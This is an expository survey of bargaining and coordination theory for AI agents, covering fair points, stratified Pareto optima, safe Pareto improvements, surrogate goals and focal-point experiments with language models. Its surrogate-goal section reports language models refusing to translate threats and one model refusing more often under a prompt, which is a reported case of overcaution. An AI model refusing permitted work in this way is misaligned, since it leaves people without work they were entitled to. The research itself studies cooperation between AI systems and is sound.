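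Player 1's demand for equal treatment is stricter than Yudkowsky's rule and can lead to worse outcomes. Suppose player 2 always cooperates 10 percentage points less often than player 1, or never cooperates if player 1 cooperates less than 10% of the time. Player 1 accepts only outcomes in which player 2 cooperates at least as often as player 1, so both players always defect.

Player 1 would do better with a fair set that follows Yudkowsky's rule. Suppose it takes (1, 1) as its fair point and requires player 2 to lose at least 0.1 for every unit of payoff that player 1 loses. Player 1 then cooperates about 87% of the time and player 2 about 77%, for payoffs of roughly 0.67 and 0.97. Player 2 could have had 1 by matching player 1, so it gains nothing by cooperating less.

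### When a spectator's preferences count

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant adds a third player to the first of these examples. This player has no actions, and its payoff is the negative of the other two players' combined payoff. Any change that helps both of them makes the third player worse off, so every outcome is Pareto efficient. The procedure could therefore choose mutual defection.

This is a serious problem for Garrabrant's goal of defining cooperative oracles, the reflective oracles that lead their users to efficient outcomes. Such an oracle has to serve every possible program, and for any program with certain preferences, another has the opposite preferences.

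Garrabrant's solution is to ask who depends on whom. Player i depends on player j if j's actions affect i's payoff or which outcomes i considers fair, or if i depends on someone else who depends on j. A change is a stratified Pareto improvement for player i if:

- player i is better off;
- everyone player i depends on is at least as well off as before;
- everyone who doesn't depend on player i acts as before.

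An outcome is a stratified Pareto optimum if no player has a stratified improvement. In the example, the two active players depend on each other but not on the spectator. More cooperation by both is a stratified improvement for each of them, because the spectator's payoff doesn't count. The spectator has no stratified improvement, because the others don't depend on it and so their actions have to stay fixed. Full cooperation is therefore the only stratified Pareto optimum.

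Diffractor's 2018 account defines the order of dependence one way but explains the conditions as if it ran the other way. Taken literally, the definition would require the active players to protect the spectator's payoff, and would let the spectator's improvements change the active players' actions. Mutual defection would then be the only optimum in the example. The rest of the account makes clear that Diffractor intended Garrabrant's order.

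A stratified improvement need not be an ordinary Pareto improvement. With the order in the correct direction, the conditions don't protect players who depend on player i if player i doesn't depend on them, as with the spectator. A commenter on that account objected that every stratified improvement is also a Pareto improvement, so the new definition can't rule out any more outcomes than the old one. This would be true if the conditions protected everybody.

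With finitely many players, a stratified optimum always exists. To construct it, one starts with a group of players who depend only on each other and chooses an efficient outcome for them from those they all consider fair. One then does the same for the next group, treating the first group's strategies as fixed.

With infinitely many players, this process may have nowhere to start. Garrabrant describes an endless line of players who each want to choose as high a number as possible between 0 and 1. Each considers it fair to choose exactly half of the previous player's number, or any number if the previous player chose 0. In any outcome they all consider fair, everyone before some point in the line chooses 0. If a player before that point chose 1 and everyone after it adjusted, nobody that player depends on would be worse off, so there is always another improvement. Garrabrant therefore also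 accepts outcomes that are limits of optimal ones, including the outcome in which everyone chooses 0. This standard is weak, but it is unnecessary in games with finitely many players.

A more practical objection is that the definition treats dependence as all or nothing. Suppose the spectator must choose which of the two active players gets a ten-billionth of a point. Both now depend on the spectator, so its preferences count in full and mutual defection is an optimum again. Garrabrant agreed that the two players should still ignore the spectator, but didn't have a better definition. Diffractor's version has a related problem. In it, a program depends on any program it asks the oracle about, so a programmer could bring in an outsider's preferences just by adding a pointless question.

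### When several outcomes remain

Diffractor also applied the idea to Chicken. Swerving is worth 2 whatever the other driver does, daring is worth 3 if the other swerves, and a crash is worth 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and expects 2. Diffractor's agent always dares if the other driver swerves with probability greater than 5/6, and otherwise dares as often as the other driver does. With a cooperative oracle, two such agents each swerve with probability 5/6 and expect 25/12, or about 2.08.

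The gain is small, and the drivers would average 2.5 each if they flipped a shared coin to decide who dares. The main advantage of the agent's rule is that it discourages aggression. If the other driver throws away the steering wheel, the agent dares too and they crash, so a driver who foresees this will keep the wheel. If the other driver makes the best reply, the agent dares and gets 3 while the other swerves and gets 2.

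In other games, a cooperative oracle leaves an important choice open. Diffractor describes two people who want to spend the evening together, but one would rather see a film and the other would rather play a board game at home. If each plans to go wherever the other is more likely to go, both meeting places are efficient outcomes that both people accept. They meet because they use the same oracle, and the oracle determines where. The same would be true of slots 1 and 2 in the Scheduling Game.

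One commenter on Garrabrant's work proposed applying the players' ideas of fairness again to the efficient outcomes that remain. Garrabrant replied that this doesn't work in general. In the original game, each player can rule out outcomes through its own choice of strategy. Once only the efficient outcomes are left, a player may need the others' help to do this.

Garrabrant later said he didn't intend to return to the subject, and referred readers to Diffractor's work. Diffractor hoped to find a single decision rule that would produce suitable behaviour in every game, instead of designing a separate response for each. Diffractor also thinks a satisfactory agent should defect against a program that always cooperates, whereas the agents that match their partner's rate of cooperation cooperate with it.

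### Where fair points come from

Yudkowsky assumes that each agent has a fair point, and Garrabrant lets each player supply its own fair set. Neither explains which fair point an agent should have. If both agents use penalties, each does best by adopting the other's fair point, because claiming more reduces its own payoff. This is true of every fair point, including very lopsided ones, so the agents still have a selection problem, now over ideas of fairness.

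A mismatch lowers payoffs much less in Armstrong's version. Two assistants that each insist on their favourite slot in the Scheduling Game get 0. In Armstrong's version, they can meet at slot 3, where each gets 1, the amount the other thinks it is due. With a penalty of one tenth, they would each expect about 0.78.

The payoffs (1, 1) are the game's Pareto meet minimum, the profile that gives each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. Armstrong's version never gives either player less than this, because what one player thinks the other is due is always the other's payoff in some efficient outcome. But *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) points out that Yudkowsky didn't prove that each player would want to take part.

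Economists study a similar problem called meta-bargaining, where players choose bargaining solutions and a procedure turns their choices into an outcome. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, proposed the procedure described earlier, which caps each player's payoff at that player's own latest demand. Yudkowsky and Armstrong instead limit a player by what the other side considers fair. Under Van Damme's procedure, Nash's rule is the only one that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. Van Damme allowed only solutions that meet certain axioms, but Trockel, in *A Universal Meta Bargaining Realization of the Nash Solution*, obtains a similar result for any number of players without restricting which solutions they can choose.

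Agents would still have to agree on a procedure, and economists have proposed several. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) shows that van Damme's procedure can lead to inefficient outcomes and proposes a modified one. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* finds undesirable properties in both van Damme's procedure and a rival one by Chun.

Anthony DiGiovanni raises a similar difficulty for Yudkowsky's rule in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). Committing to a fair demand and punishing unfair ones works if other agents do the same or choose their best reply to the commitment. But an agent that commits this way deliberately doesn't adjust its demand to the other side's. The other side may reason in the same way and commit to a larger demand without considering the first agent's.

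DiGiovanni agrees that Yudkowsky's lists of deals avoid conflict without rewarding exaggeration once both agents have agreed to use them, but one of them may prefer not to agree. Suppose an AI called Clippy is confident that another, called Friendly, will back down in an ordinary confrontation, and that Clippy wouldn't suffer much from a conflict. If Clippy agrees to use the lists, Friendly will know that the worst kind of conflict can't happen, and may therefore demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

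## Improving every outcome without agreeing on one

Clippy turned down the lists of deals because it expected to win an ordinary confrontation. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) look for changes that even such an agent could accept. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how players play a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game would have turned out. These changes leave open who wins and alter only what each result is worth.

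DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. The parties could instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning the territory as war would. Both would then avoid the losses from fighting.

### The same game with better payoffs

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setting, each player has a representative play the game for them. By default, the representatives play the original game as well as they can. The players can instead jointly tell them to consider only some of the actions and to value the outcomes differently. To know whether this helps, the players need to know how play in the new game would relate to play in the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about this.

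One assumption is that removing a strictly dominated action doesn't change how the representatives play. An action is strictly dominated if another action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. The other assumption is that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if their actions can be matched so that each player's payoffs in one game are their payoffs in the other, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. This rescaling doesn't change anyone's preferences, so it gives nobody a reason to play differently.

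Players can't easily prove to others that their representatives have the values they announced. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore use a token game. The players first commit to what they will really do after each possible combination of written actions. Each player then writes an action on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. Afterwards, a court can check whether they kept the agreement without having to know what anyone thinks or wants. Self-interested players can play the token game themselves.

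In a later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld work through a version of Chicken in which Column can also concede:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | -9, -9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Column always gets more from swerving than from conceding, so by default Column never concedes and the game is ordinary Chicken. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, 8, and a binding agreement can make use of it. Suppose the players can also pay each other. Their token game turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

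| What the players write | Payoffs in Chicken | New payoffs | How they produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write Dare | -9, -9 | -2, -2 | Both really dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
| Row writes Dare, Column Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Column concedes and Row pays Column 3 |
| Row writes Swerve, Column Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Column concedes and Row pays Column 5 |
| Both write Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Column concedes and Row pays Column 4 |

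The token game has the same structure as Chicken. If the players write down whatever they would have done in Chicken, neither can end up worse off. A driver who is sure of winning 5 still wins 5, so even that driver has no reason to refuse the change. Two drivers in the mixed equilibrium still dare with probability 1/6 each, but each now expects a payoff of 23/6 instead of 8/3.

The crash has to remain a bad outcome, because if the agreement made it harmless, both players would write Dare and the game would no longer be Chicken. A smaller multiplier would soften the crash further, but the payoffs can't total more than 8. If both players had the same formula with a multiplier of 0.4, a driver who would have won 5 would get at most 4.8.

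Payments aren't always necessary. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example of a seaway dispute, two countries can each send a navy or merely announce a claim, and can claim either the disputed part or the whole seaway. International outrage makes it a mistake for either to claim the whole, so by default they play Chicken over the disputed part, with payoffs of 5 and 0 when only one sends its navy. If both claim the whole and only one sends its navy, the total is larger, with payoffs of 8 and -1. Suppose a lottery gives the country that would have received 5 a two-thirds chance of the 8 and a one-third chance of the -1, with the other country getting the remaining payoff. The first country's expected payoff is still 5, while the other's rises from 0 to 2. In general, an original payoff of v becomes 0.6v + 2. The paper lists -5.5 each for the case where both send navies, but the formula turns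 the original -10 into -4, which the countries can achieve by choosing between war and joint control with equal probability.

### When such an improvement exists

An SPI can't change the payoffs of an efficient outcome, because any change would hurt someone. This is a severe limit because a formula that multiplies and shifts a player's payoffs can leave two different values unchanged only if it leaves them all unchanged. In ordinary Chicken, the outcomes (5, 1) and (1, 5) are both efficient, so each player's 5 and 1 must stay the same, and therefore so must the -9. Slots 1 and 2 likewise fix both players' 3 and 1 in the Scheduling Game, so token games alone can't improve either game.

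Sauerberg and Oesterheld ask how much it helps if the players can make further commitments. One is to burn utility, which means destroying part of one's own payoff. This can help because sometimes the only way to raise one player's payoff also raises the other's, and the new game then matches the original only if the other player burns the excess. With two players, burning makes an SPI possible in two cases. In the first, no outcome that survives the removal of dominated actions is efficient. In the second, the surviving outcomes include exactly one efficient pair of payoffs, and that pair gives some player their highest payoff among the surviving outcomes, which must be more than they get in at least one of the others. The extra power is modest, because where token games alone achieve nothing, adding burning can benefit only one of the two players.

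Letting the players pay each other helps more. An SPI then exists whenever no surviving outcome has the largest total payoff available in the full game. If some surviving outcomes do have that total, an SPI still exists as long as one player gets the same payoff in all of them, this payoff is that player's highest or lowest among the surviving outcomes, and the player gets a different payoff in at least one other surviving outcome. Suppose Row's win in Chicken is worth 6 instead of 5. That outcome alone now has the largest total, 7. Each of Row's payoffs v can become 0.8v + 1.2 while Column's stay the same, so Row's payoff from a crash rises from -9 to -6.

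For ordinary Chicken, payments between the drivers aren't enough, but an outsider can help. The drivers agree to both swerve, whatever moves they write down, and then pay each other to reproduce the payoffs of the original game. If both write Dare, they pay 24 to whoever holds a security that they sold beforehand, which leaves each with 3 − 12 = −9. A buyer who thinks this has a 1/36 chance of happening will pay up to 2/3 for the security, and the drivers split the price, so they end up better off in every case. The sale mustn't affect how they play, so the buyer can have no other contact with them, they can make no further commitments before the sale, and the price stays hidden until afterwards.

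To see how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. They calculated the gains assuming that each surviving outcome was equally likely.

| What the players can commit to | Games with an SPI | Mean gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A single outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| New values for representatives | 6.4% | 0.042 |
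| A token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| A token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| A token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

Payments raise the figure for a single outcome only to 10.1% and the figure for new values to 12.1%, so most of the improvement comes from combining payments with token games. But in 71% of the games that a token game with payments can improve, only one player can gain. Games with random payoffs are also a poor guide to how often real disputes allow an SPI, since a real dispute may be much more like Chicken.

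Finding an SPI can be hard in principle. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) prove that, under arbitrary assumptions about how the outcomes of different games relate, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With natural assumptions like the two above, however, chaining simple inferences is enough to find every safe improvement quickly. For example, if the outcome of game A determines that of game B, and B's determines that of game C, then A's determines C's.

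### Surrogate goals

The idea behind SPIs came from work on threats. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published and named the idea in 2017.

Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent gives up a market. Bob can give the agent a surrogate goal by making it care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she follows through, Bob loses nothing. Alice has no reason to resist the surrogate goal because, unlike a policy of never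 giving in to threats, it doesn't reduce what she can gain by making them.

But Alice also has no reason to switch if both threats serve her equally well. Bob could make the surrogate threat slightly more attractive, at a price. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) treats a threat as a bargaining problem. Let T be the harm to the target, C the cost to the threatener of carrying the threat out, and α the threat's credibility, from 0 to 1. If the target pays R to avoid the threat, it gains αT − R compared with disagreement, and the threatener gains αC + R. Nash's rule maximises the product of these gains, which gives

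R = α(T − C)/2.

If the surrogate threat is $10 cheaper to carry out, the target pays up to $5 more. The target wants the discount to be as small as possible, but Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. A target that wants to be sure of deflecting threats may need to offer a larger discount.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless threat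 that the agent should ignore, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas.

The researchers first had to write instructions that made the models' ordinary behaviour varied enough to test. Some models had seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers then sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared four methods:

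- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, here with GPT-3.5 trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32;
- a three-step procedure that detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat and answers the translation, each step in a fresh conversation;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

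The fresh conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless. If detection and translation work perfectly, the answering model receives exactly the input it would have received without the surrogate goal.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step procedure close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to see whether the models would now go out of their way to save it. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the simple prompt by a little over 5 when models could reason first and more than 10 when they couldn't. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard tests,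 mostly because the model refused more often.

The three-step procedure was therefore the best overall, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results. These models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably follow the instructions better. A more serious limitation is that the models could only give in or refuse, and no agent played the threatener. The experiment shows that developers can make an agent respond to surrogate threats in roughly the right way, but not that anyone would make such threats.

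### Programs that renegotiate

SPIs for the Scheduling Game need a different method. DiGiovanni and colleagues use programs that can read each other's code, each with a default program that can be anything. A renegotiation program first checks whether the other program also renegotiates, and plays its default if it doesn't. If both renegotiate, each computes what the two defaults would do against each other. If that outcome is inefficient, each program proposes an improvement, and they carry it out if the proposals match. Otherwise they play their defaults.

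Two stubborn assistants would name slots 1 and 2 and both get 0. If both add a rule that a clash leads to slot 3, each gets 1 instead. Neither has to be less stubborn, and each still gets its favourite slot against a program that gives way. This method doesn't assume that agents play games of the same structure in the same way, because the programs calculate what their defaults would do in the original game.

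The two assistants still have to propose the same improvement. If Row's assistant proposes slot 1 and Column's proposes slot 2, they still haven't coordinated. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It also arises for token games. The players wanted different SPIs in 8.4% of all the random games when they could combine a token game with payments, but in 0.2% when they could only give representatives new values.

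To make a match more likely, each program can announce a set of outcomes that it would accept. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. The players need to use the same rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither has a reason to prefer one rule to another, since a player can get the effect of a different rule by changing its set.

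### Why each agent will guarantee the minimum

In the Scheduling Game, each player's Pareto meet minimum, the least they get in any efficient outcome, is 1. Suppose the defaults clash and Row's program announces every outcome that gives Column exactly 1 and Row anything from 1 to 3, while Column's program announces every outcome that gives Row exactly 1 and Column anything from 1 to 3. Such outcomes exist because the players can randomise together. The two sets overlap only at (1, 1), so both players get 1.

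Row gives up nothing by making this offer. Column gets 1 from it, no more than Column would get by agreeing to slot 1, so the offer doesn't reward Column for holding out. If Column's program also accepts slot 1, Row still gets 3, because the overlap then contains both (3, 1) and (1, 1), and an efficient rule has to pick (3, 1).

Sometimes a program should make an offer only to certain partners. Suppose that with one kind of partner, Row's program would otherwise agree to meet at slot 2 half the time and not meet the other half, which is worth 0.5 to Row and 1.5 to Column. Row would like to add outcomes that still give Column 1.5 and give Row between 1 and 2.5. But if Row's program offered these to everyone, a partner who would have accepted slot 1 might also accept (2.5, 1.5), and the shared rule might pick that instead of (3, 1). Since the programs can read each other, Row's program can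 add these outcomes to its set only for partners where they help.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that whenever the players' chosen programs would leave someone below the Pareto meet minimum, each player would be at least as happy, given its own beliefs, with a version of its program that adds such offers. If all of them switch to these versions, everyone gets at least the minimum. The players can be badly wrong about which programs the others will submit, but the theorem does need several conditions:

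- The game allows a continuous range of outcomes, for example through shared randomisation.
- If someone adds outcomes to the overlap that are at least as good for everyone as the one the shared rule would have picked, the rule's new choice is no worse for anyone.
- Each player is certain that a program which doesn't renegotiate will treat a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default.
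- Each player is certain that if it adds these offers, the others will respond, if at all, only by adding outcomes of the same kind.

The offers are only guaranteed to do no harm, so the argument also assumes that a player who is indifferent will include them.

The same reasoning doesn't extend to anything better. Suppose Row also offers the coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which gives each player 2. A partner who would have accepted slot 1 might accept the coin toss too, and the rule might pick it, so the offer could leave Row with 2 instead of 3. With only the minimum guaranteed, both players can still hope for their best outcome. Holding out gives Row 3 if Column gives way and 1 if not, which is better on average than a certain 2 if Row thinks Column is more than 50% likely to give way. If Column is just as optimistic about Row, both hold out and get 1.

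More rounds of renegotiation don't guarantee players much more than the minimum, even if every round has to make someone better off. Suppose each player expects the other to give in almost completely in the last round. Each then makes only tiny concessions until that round, and they finish barely above the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds, some beliefs lead to this result in every bargaining problem with a continuous range of outcomes that includes the minimum.

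### Whether labels change how agents play

People don't always play games with the same payoff structure in the same way. In Schelling's game of heads and tails, most people in both roles said heads, which favoured A. Swapping the two words would leave the payoff structure unchanged, but the more prominent word would favour B.

A mistake about this can turn an SPI into a loss. Suppose Row would have won 5 in Chicken with Concede, but something about the token game leads the players to the opposite equilibrium, where Row gets 3. Designers can avoid the most obvious problem by keeping the actions' original names and order. But they have to change the payoffs, which can also affect which outcome stands out. In the version of Chicken where Row's win is worth 6, both drivers get 3 if they swerve. In the token game Row gets 3.6 and Column 3, so players who would have settled on the equal outcome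 no longer have one. The assumption about dominated actions has a similar weakness, because an action that nobody would choose may still affect which of the other outcomes stand out.

Whether AI agents satisfy the assumption depends on how developers build them. A program that puts all payoffs on a standard scale and ignores names will satisfy it by design, but such a program can't use focal points. Language models are less reliable. In El Mir and colleagues' Stag Hunt, merely lengthening the prompt made the models cooperate less. The simple prompt for surrogate goals also worked poorly, which shows that asking a model to treat matching threats alike doesn't ensure that it will.

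### Whether a safety net raises demands

Two drivers with airbags may be more willing to dare. This effect could be strong in the Scheduling Game. An assistant that gives way gets 1, and under the rule that a clash leads to slot 3, an assistant that holds out gets at least 1, so it has nothing to lose by holding out.

Suppose that without the safety net both assistants would play the mixed equilibrium between slots 1 and 2, in which each names its favourite slot with probability 3/4. Each would then expect 0.75. If the safety net didn't change their behaviour, they would clash five times in eight, get 1 each time instead of 0, and expect 1.375. If both respond by always holding out, each gets 1, which is still an improvement. But if Column would have given way without the safety net, Row would have got 3 and now gets only 1, so the change is no longer safe for Row.

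A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that could prevent this. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side hadn't joined the SPI. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. An agent can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, an agent that expects the other side to join might demand 60% of a resource, whether or not the other side then does. If it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join, it would have demanded 50%.

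DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation programs automatically have participation independence. The players submit their programs simultaneously, so Column's default makes the same demand whether or not Row decides to renegotiate. This is enough to give Row a reason to join, because once Column has submitted its program, Row can only gain by renegotiating. But Row still loses if Column's owner wrote a stubborn default because they were counting on the safety net. Preventing that would take foreknowledge independence, but the Center says the precise argument for requiring it is unclear. One advantage is that an agent that satisfies it won't make clashes more likely when it faces an agent that refuses to use SPIs.

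### Whether each agent would opt in

An SPI is better for everyone than the default, but an agent might prefer a third option. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setting, the default is for the representatives to play the original game with the players' true payoffs. A player might do better still by telling its representative never to swerve, and the definition of an SPI doesn't rule this out. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by allowing any program as the default, so a player who prefers the stubborn program can keep it and add renegotiation.

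Their answer assumes that nobody will punish an agent for being willing to renegotiate. The usual defence is that an agent can withdraw its offer from anyone who demands more because of it, which makes demanding more self-defeating. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees several weaknesses in this defence. An opponent might react only to whether an agent uses SPIs at all, and demand more from all agents that do. The published program also offers the minimum to any partner that uses the same kind of procedure, so the partner has little to lose by bargaining harder. The Center thinks making the offer conditional on the partner's demands would fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

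The Center has also found in unpublished work that the main argument doesn't seem to require agents to commit at the same time. The Center wants to check this more carefully, because the order in which agents commit could change their incentives.

The condition on demands is also hard to check, because it concerns what an agent would have done in a situation that didn't arise. Programs that can read each other's code can verify this, but companies, governments and most current AI systems can't. Surrogate goals might need less transparency, because if an owner gives an agent a surrogate goal and then leaves all the bargaining to it, the other side may only have to verify the goal. The Center's agenda includes the question of whether that would be enough.

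## Do different minds find the same options salient?

A safe Pareto improvement reduces the harm from a clash but not its likelihood. A focal point can prevent the clash if both agents notice the same feature and each expects the other to act on it. Two people from the same town may manage this easily, but it is less clear that a person and a language model can, or two models from different companies.

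### How often people agree

When Schelling asked 42 people to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 said heads, so two of them drawn at random would match 75% of the time. In a version where heads favours A and tails favours B, 16 of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs still said heads, so a random A and B would match 58% of the time. He also asked 40 people to claim a share of $100, with nothing for either player if the two claims came to more than $100, and 36 claimed exactly $50.

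These surveys had no comparison group, and people may just like saying heads. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden added a comparison group in 1994. Some of their subjects answered open questions, such as being asked to write down a boy's name, while others earned money for giving the same answer as an unknown partner. In the first group 9% wrote "John", compared with 50% in the second. So people who want to match don't just report whatever comes to mind. The answers alone don't show whether they are predicting what comes to other people's minds or looking for a rule that would work if everyone used it.

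Researchers measure agreement with the coordination index, the chance that two randomly drawn players choose alike. If mⱼ of n players choose option j, the index is

Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1).

The normalised index is the probability that two randomly chosen people pick the same option, multiplied by the number of options. It is about 1 if everyone chooses at random, and equals the number of options if everyone agrees. Suppose 30 of 50 people choose the same one of five options and the rest split evenly among the other four. Two people drawn at random then match 39% of the time, which gives a normalised index of 1.94.

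In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) studied how people reach agreement. They gave 14 multiple-choice questions to about 50 people in Amsterdam and another 14 to about 50 in Nottingham. Some people picked whatever they liked, some guessed a partner's choice, and some tried to coordinate with a partner. In Amsterdam, the normalised index of agreement was 1.12 for picking, 1.27 for guessing and 1.85 for coordinating. The guessers hardly agreed with each other, so prediction can't explain why the coordinators did so much better. The Amsterdam results support team reasoning.

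In Nottingham the figures were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. The figure for guessing was close to the one for coordinating, and the results support a form of level-k reasoning instead. Bardsley and colleagues conclude that the way people reason depends on the context. There may therefore be no single human process for an AI system to imitate.

### Language models on the same questions

Aharon and colleagues gave both sets of questions to more than 20 language models. Each model answered every question 30 times for each of three orderings of the options. This table gives the normalised index for people, for three large Llama models pooled, and for two large Qwen models pooled. The last two columns come from a prompt about local culture.

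| | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

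With the ordinary prompt, the models agreed at least as often as people did in almost every row. Trying to match makes people agree much more often but the models only slightly more often, so the models' advantage is largest for picking, where nobody gains by matching.

The order of the options may also inflate the models' scores. The models often chose the first option listed, and the options appeared in only three orders. A model that always chose the first of five options would score at least 1.63, regardless of what the options were.

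Models from different families agree less. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, the models stayed competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people were clearly better at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham. They write that people keep this lead even over a single family, but Llama is ahead in their own figures, shown in the table above.

Three Nottingham questions gave the models particular trouble:

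- **Times of the week.** The options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who tried to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers.
- **Places.** From Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida. The models tended to take whichever came first.
- **Prizes.** People chose "win money" over champagne, chocolate, a trophy or nothing, and scored 4.33 out of a possible 5. The models leaned towards chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than when they were merely picking.

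On another question, many models chose 1979 from a list of years because it was the only prime number. Most people chose 2000.

Longer reasoning didn't help. At higher reasoning-effort settings, OpenAI's GPT-oss models often wrote elaborate arguments and then chose the first option anyway. Telling the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham worked much better, raising the score on the times of the week to 4.74. But this prompt also dropped the ordinary prompt's description of the partner as another language model, so either change could explain the improvement.

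For the question about places, the culture prompt made no difference, but a prompt to choose the odd one out did. Nearly all the models then chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States, and their coordination score rose to 2.86, close to the 2.88 for people. But most people chose Florida, so a model choosing Ontario would fail to coordinate with them.

Aharon and colleagues also asked models to use a map to predict where searchers had found each of 65 missing hikers. Prompts about landmarks and human movement helped only when the hiker had ended up somewhere distinctive, such as a trail junction. In those cases, the best prompt reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. A lost hiker isn't necessarily trying to match anyone else's choice of location, so this tests how well models judge what attracts people more than how well they coordinate.

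### Matching a person with a model

A person and a model may not agree even when people mostly agree with each other and models do too. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the normalised coordination index was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham than for people alone. The mixture still includes pairs of people and pairs of model answers, so if half the answers came from the model, the Nottingham figure implies that a person and the model matched no more often than they would by choosing at random.

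Open questions give a more encouraging result. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 Americans and 16 language models for answers such as a city, a colour or a positive number. These were the most common answers from those trying to match a partner of their own kind:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | rose, 84% | rose, 95% |
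| Colour | blue, 60% | blue, 82% |
| City | New York, 50% | Paris, 53% |
| Car maker | Ford, 47% | Toyota, 98% |
| Letter | A, 73% | E, 50% |
| Month | November, 36% | January, 51% |
| Number | 2, 33% | 1, 79% |

The people took the survey on 24 November, which probably explains their favourite month. The models had no such shared moment to draw on.

Based on the most common answers to all 12 questions, a randomly drawn person and a randomly drawn model would match about 30% of the time, almost as often as two people did (31%). The estimated rate varies widely by question, from 80% for flowers to about 11% for athletes. People and models might match more often if they were trying to match each other, which neither was doing in this experiment.

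### Shared habits or reasoning about the partner

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a forum post, tested models from several companies. A commenter objected that the models' agreement "looks like shared bias, not mutual reasoning". Models learn from similar text, so they may give the same answer whether or not they reason about each other. A shared habit is enough for two agents who only want to meet, but it will fail if one of them is paired with a partner who has different habits. An agent that reasons about its partner may be able to adjust.

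Ballestero and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two. Some subjects could give any valid answer, some tried to match a partner's answer, and some tried to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two subjects gave the same answer.

| | Any answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| A model and its copy | 58% | 72% | 27% |
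| Two models, averaged over all pairings | 36% | 52% | 8% |

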